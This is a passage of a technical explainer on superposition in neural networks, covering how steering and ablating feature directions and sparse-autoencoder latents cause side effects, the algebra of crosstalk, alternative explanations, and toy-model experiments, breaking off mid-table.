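# Side Effects of Steering and Ablating Features as Evidence of Superposition

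## Features as directions, and how they are amplified or removed

Superposition occurs when a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this passage mentions a dog", and researchers usually model it as a direction in the network's internal activity. If there are more directions than dimensions, some must overlap, so strengthening or deleting one feature should disturb unrelated ones. Researchers who do this in language models report unintended changes, but it is harder to tell how much of the change comes from overlap, because a badly chosen feature, a real connection between two concepts, or too strong an intervention would have similar effects.

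### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that successive layers revise. The numbers at a given layer for a given input are that layer's activations. Most current language models are transformers, whose central object is the residual stream. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) defines this stream as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes its input from that sum and adds its own output to it. Anything an experimenter adds to the stream at one layer is therefore available to every later layer, which makes the stream a convenient place to intervene.

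It would be simple if each coordinate of a layer, each neuron, stood for one property of the text. Some nearly do, but in language models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters Gurnee and colleagues also found many early neurons that respond to a jumble of unrelated phrases. The alternative is to look for features in combinations of neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activation vector $h$ as a weighted sum of directions:

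$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. In word vectors, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had their own direction. Only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear, so the features themselves may be complicated functions of the text.

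That features are directions is a working assumption, and it fits some features better than others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which days of the week and months lie around a circle in a plane. No single direction captures that shape, though researchers still dispute whether the circle is one feature or several correlated ones squeezed together.

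### Why a network would store more features than it has dimensions

A space with $m$ dimensions can hold at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap between two directions is their cosine similarity, which is 0 if they are perpendicular, 1 if they coincide, and −1 if they point opposite ways. Reading one feature along its direction also picks up a share of every overlapping feature that is present, and this error is called interference.

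Sharing dimensions is worthwhile, despite the errors it causes, because features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, two features in a single dimension. Each feature equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the network stores $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that reads a positive $h$ as the first feature and a negative $h$ as the second is wrong only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$. The expected squared error over the two features is therefore $2p^2$. Storing only the first feature and always guessing zero for the second gives an expected error of $p$. For features present once in a hundred inputs, the errors are 0.0002 and 0.01, a fiftyfold difference, but at $p = 1/2$ they are equal. The decoder has to be nonlinear, because a linear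 readout of $h$ explains at most half the variance of either feature, however rare the two become.

Whether training actually arrives at such an arrangement is an empirical matter, and Elhage and colleagues tested it on networks small enough to inspect. They generated inputs with 20 artificial features, each zero with a chosen probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed them into 5 dimensions with a matrix $W$ and rebuilt them as

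$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b)$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and $b$ is a learned offset. With features present all the time, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser it began to store extra ones, first in opposed pairs like the two-feature case above and then in more elaborate arrangements. A version without the ReLU never did this. The ReLU, together with a negative offset, cuts off small amounts of interference before they reach the output.

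Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks. Nobody has a list of a large language model's true features, so nobody can check whether they outnumber its dimensions. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are weaker evidence of superposition than they seem. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees makes every neuron respond to both features, while the overlap between the directions stays at zero. Gurnee and colleagues found stronger evidence in groups of early neurons that each respond to many unrelated phrases but together identify one compound term, such as "social security". They interpret this as superposition in a trained model, but don't claim to have shown that the model has more features than neurons.

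### Estimating a direction

To push on a feature, an experimenter first needs its direction, and in a trained model that direction has to be estimated. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model of the company Anthropic. The encoder computes how active each unit, or latent, should be, and the decoder adds up one direction per latent:

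$$z_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat{h} = b_0 + \sum_i z_i(h)\, d_i$$

The vector $e_i$ detects latent $i$ and the vector $d_i$ writes it back; the two need not point the same way. With each $d_i$ scaled to length one, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(h)$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes latent activity so that most latents stay at zero on any given token. The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained.

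Templeton and colleagues call these units "features". Shi and colleagues prefer "latents", since it is uncertain whether a unit matches a feature of the model. Their caution is justified because the training objective doesn't refer to the model's own features. It favours dictionaries that reconstruct activations accurately using few active latents, and the latents it produces change with the dictionary's size. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest of the three SAEs became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet even the largest SAE had latents for only about 60 percent of them. Finer latents also don't necessarily match the underlying features better. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of artificial data with exactly two underlying features, in which a dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the training objective than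 the best dictionary of two.

Absorption is a failure that can be mistaken for a side effect. In one SAE for the model Gemma-2-2B, a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short", and a latent for "short" itself carried the information about the first letter. Removing the "short" latent therefore damaged the model's ability to name that letter, which would look like damage to an unrelated ability to someone relying on the latent's label. But Shi and colleagues also give a small construction in which absorption lowers the sparsity penalty even though the two true feature directions are perpendicular, so this kind of damage does not require superposition.

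The other common estimate requires no dictionary. The experimenter collects a set $P$ of examples that show some behaviour and a set $N$ that do not, records the activations at the same layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

The result is a difference-of-means direction. Subtracting the averages cancels what the two sets have in common and keeps every average difference between them, including unwanted ones. Gurnee and colleagues describe this problem for classifiers trained on activations, and it applies equally to averages. If the examples are politicians' names and the counterexamples are random words, the direction may capture "is a person" as much as "is a politician".

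Templeton and colleagues compared latents with difference-of-means directions in seven cases where steering with a latent had worked. They computed the difference-of-means directions from the one or two examples that had been enough to find each latent, and steering with these directions mostly failed to change the behaviour as expected. The test was hard for difference-of-means directions because it used very few examples and only cases where the latent had already worked. Templeton and colleagues say the result does not count against such directions in general.

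### Four ways to intervene

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations, or fixing a latent at a chosen value, while the model runs. Ablation means removing something, and it has two forms that are easy to confuse. In the formulas below, $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the added direction, $c$ is the latent's fixed value, and $\hat{v}$ is the direction $v$ scaled to length one.

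| Operation | Activations afterwards | Where it changes anything |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a direction | $h + \alpha v$ | everywhere, by the same amount |
| Clamping a latent | $h + (c - z_i(h))\, d_i$ | wherever the latent is not already at $c$ |
| Directional ablation | $h - (\hat{v} \cdot h)\, \hat{v}$ | wherever $h$ has a component along $v$ |
| Latent ablation | $h - z_i(h)\, d_i$ | only where the latent is active |

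The clamping formula follows from the procedure of Templeton and colleagues. They split the activations into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, change one latent in the reconstruction, and add the error back unchanged, so the activations change only along that latent's decoder direction. On text where the latent is normally inactive, which for a sparse latent is nearly all text, clamping it at $c$ is the same as adding $c$ times its decoder direction. The two kinds of steering therefore differ mainly in where the direction comes from.

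Latent ablation clamps a latent's activity at zero, while directional ablation removes the activations' whole component along a direction, including any part that comes from other latents. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and two latents, one with decoder direction $(1, 0)$ and activity 2, the other with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and activity 5. If the SAE reconstructs the layer perfectly and has no offset, the activations are $(5, 4)$. Ablating the first latent leaves $(3, 4)$, which still has a component of 3 along the first direction from the second latent. Directional ablation along the first direction leaves $(0, 4)$. Latent ablation therefore preserves the second latent's contribution, at least to the extent that the SAE has divided the activity correctly.

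A side effect is any change outside the intended target, whatever its cause. Experimenters look for side effects in both the model's activations and its outputs. They can run an SAE on the altered activations to see which other latents have changed, or compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention. They can also have human raters or another language model check the generated text for unintended changes in behaviour, and use standard benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, to test whether general ability has dropped. Overlap between features is a property of the activations, so changes measured further from the activations have more possible causes besides overlap.

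### The Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known case of steering produced striking results that reveal little about their causes. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in their largest SAE that had essentially all of its strongest activations on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped it at every token to ten times its maximum value on the SAE's training data, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic put a steered version online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll if a user asked how to spend ten dollars, and would respond to a request for a love story with one about a car longing to cross the bridge. When Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate", according to his blog post, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*.

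Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change". The arithmetic is precise because it moves the activations along only one direction, but we cannot tell from the published conversations what later layers do with the altered activations. A bridge mentioned in an answer about pelicans is not evidence that features overlap, because the clamp acted on every token and the concept would have appeared everywhere even if all the model's features were perpendicular.

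If amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge latent had also brought up Alcatraz or tourism in general, there would be several possible explanations. The latent might be broader than its name. It responds weakly to other monuments and tourist attractions, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical reading published soon afterwards, argues that the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time the latent is active. The amplification might also have been too strong. Templeton and colleagues usually had to go beyond a latent's natural range to get interesting results, and at around a hundred times the natural maximum the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Or the concepts might be related, as a bridge and an island in the same bay are.

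Overlap between directions is another possible cause of side effects, but here it can't be separated from the relation between the concepts. When Templeton and colleagues looked up the latents whose decoder directions lie closest to that of the bridge, they found Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park in San Francisco, with Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further off. The directions that overlap most with the bridge's belong to related things, so an unwanted appearance of Alcatraz would fit both explanations equally well. Templeton and colleagues list interference between imperfectly perpendicular features as one possible reason why their latents become less specific at weak activations, along with a flawed SAE and a slightly wrong label, but they did not try to tell these apart. Outsiders could not easily do so either, because the model is proprietary, and dlouapre, in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, knew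 of no public reproduction of the demonstration. Such a demonstration shows that a direction influences behaviour, but identifying the cause of a side effect also requires measuring features unrelated to the target and predicting how far overlap alone should move them.

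## What overlap between directions predicts, and what else would look the same

Simple algebra gives the size of the side effects that overlap should cause. Steering should disturb an overlapping feature far more than ablation does, and many of the disturbances should be too small to reach the output. But causes that don't require a shortage of dimensions would produce some of the same observations, so a test is useful only if it distinguishes overlap from those causes.

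### What a push does to another feature

Write the activations once more as a sum of features, $h = \sum_k f_k w_k$, with each $w_k$ scaled to length one. This is the feature's write direction, along which the network adds it to the activations. Suppose that later layers detect feature $j$ by taking the dot product of the activations with a read direction $v_j$. Shi and colleagues split the result into a signal and interference, plus a remainder for anything the features don't account for, which is left out here:

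$$v_j \cdot h = \underbrace{(v_j \cdot w_j)\, f_j}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k \neq j} (v_j \cdot w_k)\, f_k}_{\text{interference}}$$

Steering with strength $a$ along feature $i$ replaces $h$ with $h + a w_i$, so the readout of $j$ changes by

$$\Delta_j = a\,(v_j \cdot w_i)$$

The shift is the same on every input, whether or not $j$ is present, and pushing in the opposite direction flips its sign. If the later layers read $j$ along its own write direction, the dot product is the overlap between the two features. Suppose a feature typically has a value of 1 when it is present. Then, at an overlap of 0.1, a push of 10 adds 1.0 to the readout of $j$, as much as $j$ typically adds when it is present.

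In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) state this prediction for SAE latents and use it to explain why some latents need a smaller steering coefficient than others. They searched for the smallest coefficient at which each latent raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on a fixed set of 100 safety-related prompts. Latents with many close neighbours in the dictionary generally needed smaller coefficients. The rank correlation between crowding and the required coefficient was −0.546 over 73 latents in Google's Gemma-2-9B, and between −0.16 and −0.27 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, depending on the layer and the measure of crowding. Khan and colleagues suggest that steering along one latent also activates neighbours that promote refusal. This fits the formula, but those neighbours contribute to the intended effect, and the experiment did not measure effects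 on anything other than refusal.

The formula for $\Delta_j$ holds for any vectors. So if an experimenter pushes along one direction and the projection onto an overlapping one moves by the predicted amount at the same layer, that only confirms the arithmetic. The experimenter still has to find out whether later layers respond to the shift and why the two directions overlap.

### Reading and writing along different directions

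The standard summary of overlap is the Gram matrix, which lists the dot product of every pair of write directions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes it as the classic way to study interference. The matrix is symmetric because $w_i \cdot w_j = w_j \cdot w_i$, so if the network reads every feature along its write direction, pushing feature $i$ should shift feature $j$ as much as an equal push on $j$ shifts $i$. If the read directions $v$ differ from the write directions $w$, then $v_j \cdot w_i$ and $v_i \cdot w_j$ can be quite different.

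A one-way side effect, like those found in later experiments between some pairs of behaviours, is compatible with overlap, because later layers may read a feature along a different direction from the one it is written along. Suppose two features in two dimensions have write directions $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, which overlap by 0.6. Later layers read feature 2 along $w_2$, but read feature 1 along $v_1 = (1, -0.75)$, whose dot product is 1 with $w_1$ and 0 with $w_2$. Pushing feature 1 by one unit then raises feature 2 by 0.6, while pushing feature 2 has no effect on feature 1. SAEs also have separate read and write directions. Pushing by $a$ along latent $i$'s decoder direction $d_i$ changes the input to latent $j$ by $a\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$, where $e_j$ is $j$'s encoder vector. The crowding measures of Khan and colleagues instead compare decoder directions with each other.

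In this small example the network could get rid of crosstalk entirely by reading feature 2 along $(0, 1.25)$. That is impossible once there are more features than dimensions. Suppose there are $n$ features in $m$ dimensions and each read direction registers its own feature at full strength. The $n \times n$ matrix of the numbers $v_j \cdot w_i$ has ones on its diagonal, but its rank is at most $m$, since everything passes through $m$ dimensions. The squared entries of such a matrix add up to at least $n^2/m$, which leaves at least

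$$\frac{n(n-m)}{m}$$

for the entries off the diagonal. Shi and colleagues give this bound for features read along their own unit-length write directions, and the argument from rank covers any other linear readout of full strength as well.

The bound sets a minimum for the total crosstalk but not how it is distributed. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features often formed small groups, and only features in the same group overlapped. If a group is a pair of features with opposite directions, pushing one would shift the other by the same amount in the opposite direction and leave all other features unchanged. If the directions are spread out more evenly, the same push moves nearly every feature slightly.

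### How large a typical overlap is

Random directions give a rough estimate of how much overlap to expect. The cosine similarity of two random directions in $m$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{m}$. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a small model often used in steering experiments, has 2,304 dimensions, so a typical overlap is 1/48, or about 0.021. Steering a feature by ten times its typical activation would then raise or lower an unrelated feature by about a fifth of that typical activation.

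That is a small change, but it happens to every feature at once. One dictionary that Khan and colleagues used for this model has 16,384 features. Among that many random directions, about one in twenty would overlap with a given direction by more than twice the typical amount. The largest overlap would probably be around 0.08, so a push of ten would add or subtract about 0.8.

A network can't make its features overlap much less than random directions do. For 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, the bound above implies a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.019. Quadrupling the number of dimensions only halves the typical random overlap, to about 0.010. The drop would be roughly the same even if the network used the extra dimensions to represent more features. The features can all be perpendicular only if there are at least as many dimensions as features.

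### Why ablation should leak less

Directional ablation subtracts the component of the activations along $w_i$. Consider an input on which feature $i$ is absent and only $j$ is present, so that $h = f_j w_j$, and let $c$ be the overlap between the two. The component along $w_i$ is $c f_j$. Subtracting it changes the readout of $j$, taken along its write direction, by

$$-(c f_j)\,(w_j \cdot w_i) = -c^2 f_j$$

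One factor of $c$ comes from how much of $j$ lies along the ablated direction, and the other from how much of that part lies along $j$'s own direction. At an overlap of 0.1, ablation removes 1 percent of $j$.

Other active features add slightly to the component that ablation removes. With a hundred of them at value 1 and random overlaps, the component along $w_i$ is typically about 0.21, and removing it shifts the readout of $j$ by about 0.004. If feature $i$ is present, the readout of $j$ falls from $f_j + c f_i$ to $(1 - c^2) f_j$. With both features at 1 and an overlap of 0.1, the readout falls from 1.1 to 0.99, mostly because ablation removes the interference from $i$.

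Ablating latent $i$ is equivalent to steering with strength $-z_i$ on the inputs where the latent is active, and to doing nothing elsewhere. It changes $j$ by $-z_i\,(v_j \cdot d_i)$. On a text where the latent never fires, ablation should not change the model's output at all. If the output does change, the procedure is at fault. For example, the experimenter may have replaced the activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction.

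| Intervention | Change in the readout of $j$ | Overlap 0.1 | Overlap 0.021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering along $i$ with strength 10 | $a c$ | +1.0 | +0.21 |
| Directional ablation of $i$; only $j$ present, at 1 | $-c^2 f_j$ | −0.01 | −0.0004 |
| Latent ablation where latent $i$ is at 1 | $-c z_i$ | −0.1 | −0.021 |
| Latent ablation where latent $i$ is silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At an overlap of 0.1, steering by ten therefore disturbs $j$ a hundred times as much as directional ablation does, and at the typical random overlap, nearly five hundred times as much. Directional ablation would remove half of an unrelated feature only if the overlap were about 0.71. Repeating the ablation at every layer doesn't compound the loss, because what remains of $j$ has no component along the ablated direction. So small overlaps are a poor explanation when ablating one direction badly damages an apparently unrelated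 ability.

### Leaks that stay below a threshold

The readout so far has been linear, but in real networks it is usually nonlinear. Suppose that later layers compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_j \cdot h - t)$ with a threshold $t$ of 0.3. If feature $j$ is absent and the overlap is 0.1, a push has no effect until its strength passes 3, and at 10 the readout is 0.7 instead of the 1.0 that a linear readout would give. At an overlap of 0.021, the push would have to exceed about 14 to have any effect. A negative overlap has no effect on an absent feature, since the readout cannot go below zero. Elhage and colleagues describe negative interference as free for this reason, provided that only one feature is present.

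When $j$ is present, the threshold gives no such protection. If $j$ has value 1, its readout is 0.7 without steering, and a push of 10 at an overlap of 0.1 raises it to 1.7. At an overlap of −0.1, a push of 7 reduces the readout to zero. Testing for crosstalk only on inputs where $j$ is absent will therefore miss much of it. Such tests may also suggest the wrong cause, because a side effect that begins suddenly at some steering strength could be a leak that grows steadily and then crosses the threshold.

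Gurnee and colleagues give names to the two situations. In alternating interference one feature is present, the other is absent, and the network has to recognise which. In simultaneous interference both are present, and the network has to recognise both without mistaking them for one feature at double strength. With two features that are either on or off and overlap by $c$, a readout along the first feature's direction gives the following values:

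- neither present: 0
- only the second: $c$
- only the first: 1
- both: $1 + c$

A threshold between $c$ and 1 is enough to tell them apart. To handle the simultaneous case, the network must also treat 1 and $1 + c$ as the same, which is harder for the nonlinear functions in a transformer.

If two features occur independently, each with probability $p$, alternating interference has probability $2p(1-p)$ and simultaneous interference has probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$, these are about 2 percent and 0.01 percent. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the benefit of storing a feature is also proportional to $p$, so whether superposition is worthwhile depends mostly on the harm from simultaneous interference, which is negligible for rare, uncorrelated features.

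Steering upsets this balance. If an experimenter adds feature $i$ at every token, the two features are active together whenever $j$ occurs, so the probability of simultaneous interference rises from $p^2$ to $p$, a hundredfold increase at $p = 0.01$. Gurnee and colleagues describe mutually exclusive features, such as those for the compound terms "social security" and "prime factors", as especially well suited to sharing dimensions because they never occur at the same point in a text. Adding one everywhere produces a combination that the model never had to handle in training. On this account, the worst crosstalk should occur between features that normally exclude each other, a pattern that a real connection between concepts would rarely produce.

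### Causes other than crosstalk

The most ordinary alternative explanation is that the concepts are related. If a later layer computes "places in San Francisco Bay" from the bridge feature, amplifying that feature will bring up Alcatraz even if the bridge and Alcatraz directions are perpendicular. The relation may be one-way. For example, a text about animals need not mention dogs, even though a text about dogs is about animals. Related features also tend to lie close together, as the neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge latent did, so these side effects would correlate with overlap even if overlap didn't cause them.

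An impure direction, one that mixes several features, is harder to tell apart from overlap. Estimated directions can be contaminated without superposition, although *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) discusses contamination as a problem of superposition. Suppose "is a politician" and "is a person" are perpendicular features, and the difference-of-means direction contains equal amounts of both. Scaled to length one, this direction overlaps with "is a person" by 0.71, so a push of 10 adds 7.1 to that feature. The side effect follows the formula for $\Delta_j$ exactly, even though the model's features do not overlap. A latent that is mislabelled or has absorbed part of another feature causes the same problem.

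Training may also place correlated features close together because the overlap is useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, and the networks gave them similar directions, so that interference from one helped to reconstruct the other. With 200 dimensions, words grouped into clusters by meaning. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay, a common practice that penalises large weights during training. Gurnee and colleagues had reported the opposite tendency, that toy models avoid overlap between features that occur together. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of real text, in which a few broad patterns account for much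 of the correlation between words and a narrow layer can use them. This overlap counts as superposition when features outnumber dimensions, but its side effects aren't crosstalk in the sense used here, because the overlapping features are related.

A strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, because training adjusts later layers only to activations within a certain range. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Cassano and colleagues tried to erase concepts from image generators by setting SAE latents to strongly negative values. At the median setting, 45 to 100 percent of the altered activations, depending on the SAE, were outside the normal size range. A vision-language model detected visible flaws in 43 to 61 percent of the resulting images, compared with 1 or 2 percent of images from the unmodified generators.

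Finally, two features with perpendicular directions may both affect the same later mechanism. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) traces the latents that influence one important latent in layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B. Latents in neighbouring layers often have similar decoder directions and appear to work by adding the important latent's pattern directly. Latents further away have less similar directions and activate it through more complicated computations. Steering can cause side effects in this second way even if the features' directions don't overlap at the steered layer. Defining the read direction as whatever direction most changes the final behaviour would make every side effect count as overlap, so the hypothesis would no longer rule anything out.

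### Tests that separate them

The table compares the predictions. The symmetry row covers whether pushing $j$ would affect $i$ as much as pushing $i$ affects $j$.

| Test | Crosstalk | Real relation | Impure direction | Correlated features placed close | Push too strong | Shared later mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do unrelated targets change? | Yes | No | If they were mixed in the examples | Rarely | Yes, broadly | Possibly |
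| Does the effect follow overlap? | Yes | Only through similarity of meaning | Yes | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| Is it symmetric? | If read and write directions coincide | Often not | Often not | If read and write directions coincide | No clear pattern | Not necessarily |
| How does it vary with strength? | In proportion, above any threshold | Present at normal strengths | In proportion, above any threshold | In proportion, above any threshold | Appears outside the normal range | May jump or level off |
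| What do random directions do? | Leak slightly into many features | Little | Little | Little | Similar damage at the same size | Little |
| What if the push is made orthogonal to $j$'s read direction? | Effect disappears | Persists | Disappears | Disappears | Persists | Persists |
| What happens in a wider network? | Shrinks | Persists | Persists | Shrinks | No clear prediction | Persists |

No single row is decisive. An effect that follows overlap is consistent with crosstalk, an impure direction and closely placed correlated features. It can also come from a real relation between the concepts if the experimenter doesn't control for meaning. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) therefore pairs each target feature with others that differ from it in meaning to varying degrees, and includes both similarity of meaning and interference in its regressions. This control depends on how well meaning is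 measured, and two concepts may be linked in the training data in ways that their labels don't reveal.

Pushing in random directions is the natural way to test whether side effects come from pushing too hard. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares a joint push on SAE latents in a Gemma model with random pushes of the same total size. The joint push made 58.3 percent of outputs degenerate, compared with 1.7 percent for the random pushes. Size alone therefore cannot explain the damage in that experiment, though an impure direction or a shared later mechanism still could.

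The same control is less informative about crosstalk, because a random push also affects many features. If $n$ features are spread as evenly as possible through $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps of any direction with all the features add up to $n/m$. With 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, the total is 7.1. For a push along a feature's own direction, the target accounts for 1.0 of this total and the other features for 6.1, whereas for a random push nearly all of it falls on unintended features. Measured by total disturbance, steering a real feature would therefore look no worse than steering at random, even though crosstalk occurs in both cases. To detect crosstalk, an experimenter has to check whether the features that change are those with the largest overlaps with the steered direction.

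Orthogonalisation removes from the steering direction its component along another direction $u$, scaled to length one:

$$w_i^{\perp} = w_i - (w_i \cdot u)\,u$$

At an overlap of 0.1, orthogonalising the steering direction against the other feature's direction weakens the push on the intended feature by only 1 percent, if the network reads that feature along its write direction. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tries this in a preliminary experiment on giving way to a user without good reason and changing an answer with good reason, two behaviours that a model should keep separate. If the side effect disappears, it is less likely to come from a relation computed in later layers. The steering direction could still be impure, because orthogonalisation would remove the contamination too.

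The procedure works only if $u$ is the direction along which the network reads the protected feature. In the two-dimensional example above, pushing along $w_2$ had no effect on feature 1. Making $w_2$ perpendicular to $w_1$ changes it to $(0, 0.8)$, whose dot product with $v_1$ is −0.6, so the correction creates a side effect. The procedure also cannot protect every feature at once, because 2,304 independent read directions span a 2,304-dimensional space, and no nonzero push is perpendicular to all of them.

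Changing a network's width tests more directly whether a shortage of dimensions causes side effects. Prieto and colleagues also trained small networks on 12 artificial features whose correlations ran in a circle. Very narrow networks arranged the feature directions in a circle too, but with 12 dimensions the directions became perpendicular. Shi and colleagues describe a similar control in which directions became perpendicular at full width and none of 1,000 adversarial attacks (small input changes meant to cause errors) succeeded. A side effect that survives such widening must have another cause. If it disappears, that would not show whether the features involved were unrelated or correlated.

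Retraining can help with that last distinction. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), the source of the attack experiments, trained ten toy classifiers for each kind of data and compared which pairs of classes overlapped. With 30 uncorrelated classes in 10 dimensions, the overlap patterns in separately trained networks had a correlation of only 0.17, compared with 0.88 when correlations ran through all the classes. Overlap between unrelated features seems to depend largely on chance during training, whereas the data determine much of the overlap between related ones. If this holds more widely, crosstalk should affect different features each time someone retrains the same network from scratch, while side effects that come from the data should recur. Repeated training is practical for toy networks, but rarely for large language models.

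## Toy networks in which the true features are known

Researchers who train a small network on artificial data choose the features, can read each feature's direction from the weights, and can make the features occur independently of one another. Side effects then have fewer possible causes, because the features are unrelated and correlations between them can't influence the directions they are given in training. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) ran the most direct experiment of this kind, ablating and steering known features and recording the effect on every output. The paper is a preprint, and its counts come from very few training runs.

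### Ablating and steering known features

Bal used Elhage and colleagues' compress-and-rebuild network with 32 features and 8 dimensions. Each feature was zero in 95 percent of inputs and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Errors on each feature counted 10 percent less than errors on the one before it. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22.

Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the eight-dimensional activations. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ most active latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. The good SAE kept 4 latents and the degraded one kept 13, although an average input contains only about one of the 22 features. The degraded SAE reconstructed the activations more accurately, with an error of 0.0003 against 0.0106 for the good one, but few of its latents pointed along true features.

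For each of the 22 features, Bal found the latent whose decoder direction had the largest cosine similarity to the feature's direction, ignoring the sign. A feature counted as recovered if that similarity was at least 0.90. To ablate a latent, Bal presented its feature alone, set the latent to zero, and passed the SAE's reconstruction through the network's own output stage. To steer, Bal took inputs without the feature and forced the latent to a fixed value. The specificity of either intervention is

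$$S_i = \frac{\text{average change in output } i}{\text{average absolute change in the other 31 outputs}}$$

where a change in output $i$ counts as positive if it goes in the intended direction. Bal ran the audit twice. The rerun fixed the order of every arithmetic operation so that others could reproduce it exactly, and training ended with different weights.

| | Good SAE, first run | Good SAE, rerun | Degraded SAE, first run | Degraded SAE, rerun |
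|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched latents that never fired for their feature | 2 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Median specificity of ablation | 168.8 | 133.8 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Median specificity of steering | 149.9 | 37.7 | 21.4 | 16.9 |

Specificity can make an intervention look cleaner than it is, because its denominator is an average over the 31 other outputs, ten of which belong to features that the network had dropped. The total change across all 31 is more informative. In the rerun of the good SAE, a typical ablation has a specificity of 134, so the changes in the other outputs add up to about 23 percent of the effect on the target (31 divided by 133.8). For typical steering, the total is 82 percent. In the degraded SAE, steering changes the other outputs by more in total than it changes the target.

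If the outputs were linear, ablation and steering along the same latent would have the same specificity, because the size of the push cancels out. The ReLU could explain why steering did worse. During ablation only the target feature was present, so the other outputs were near zero and the ReLU could hide small changes in them. The steering inputs may have contained other features, and the ReLU would not hide changes in their outputs in the same way. But the two medians were close for the good SAE in the first run, so this difference may not be reliable. Bal also doesn't check whether the outputs that changed most were those whose directions overlap most with the target's, although the weights would have allowed it, so the experiment measures the size of the side effects but not how much comes from overlap and how much from errors in the SAE.

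Bal calls a latent causally inert if it never fires when its matched feature is present. Ablating such a latent changes nothing and so has no side effects. In the first run, 17 of the degraded SAE's 22 matched latents were inert, mostly because other latents filled the 13 available places. Bal's abstract overstates this result by describing the 77 percent as features that had passed the 0.90 bar. The 22 matches include good and bad ones, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 inert latents as above the bar, at 0.92. The rerun applied the bar first and found 3 inert latents among 18. The good SAE's result is more surprising, because its two inert latents matched their features with similarities above 0.999.

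### A pair of opposite directions

In the rerun, all five inert matches come from pairs of features with opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, for example, have a cosine similarity of −0.9998, and both match latent 78 in the good SAE. The latent always fires when feature 1 appears alone, and ablating it then has a specificity of 535. It never fires for feature 8, so ablating it has no effect, but forcing it to a negative value raises feature 8 with a specificity of 310. Across the five cases, steering had specificities of 143 to 310. The cases are not all independent, since two of the three distinct pairs occur in both SAEs.

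A one-dimensional version shows how this happens. Let feature 1 point along +1 and feature 8 along −1, and leave out the network's small offset. The activation is $a = f_1 - f_8$, and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$. The latent also computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ and writes along +1. If the interventions change only the latent's contribution, they give these outputs for features 1 and 8:

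| Present in the input | Latent | Outputs before | After ablating the latent | After forcing it to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
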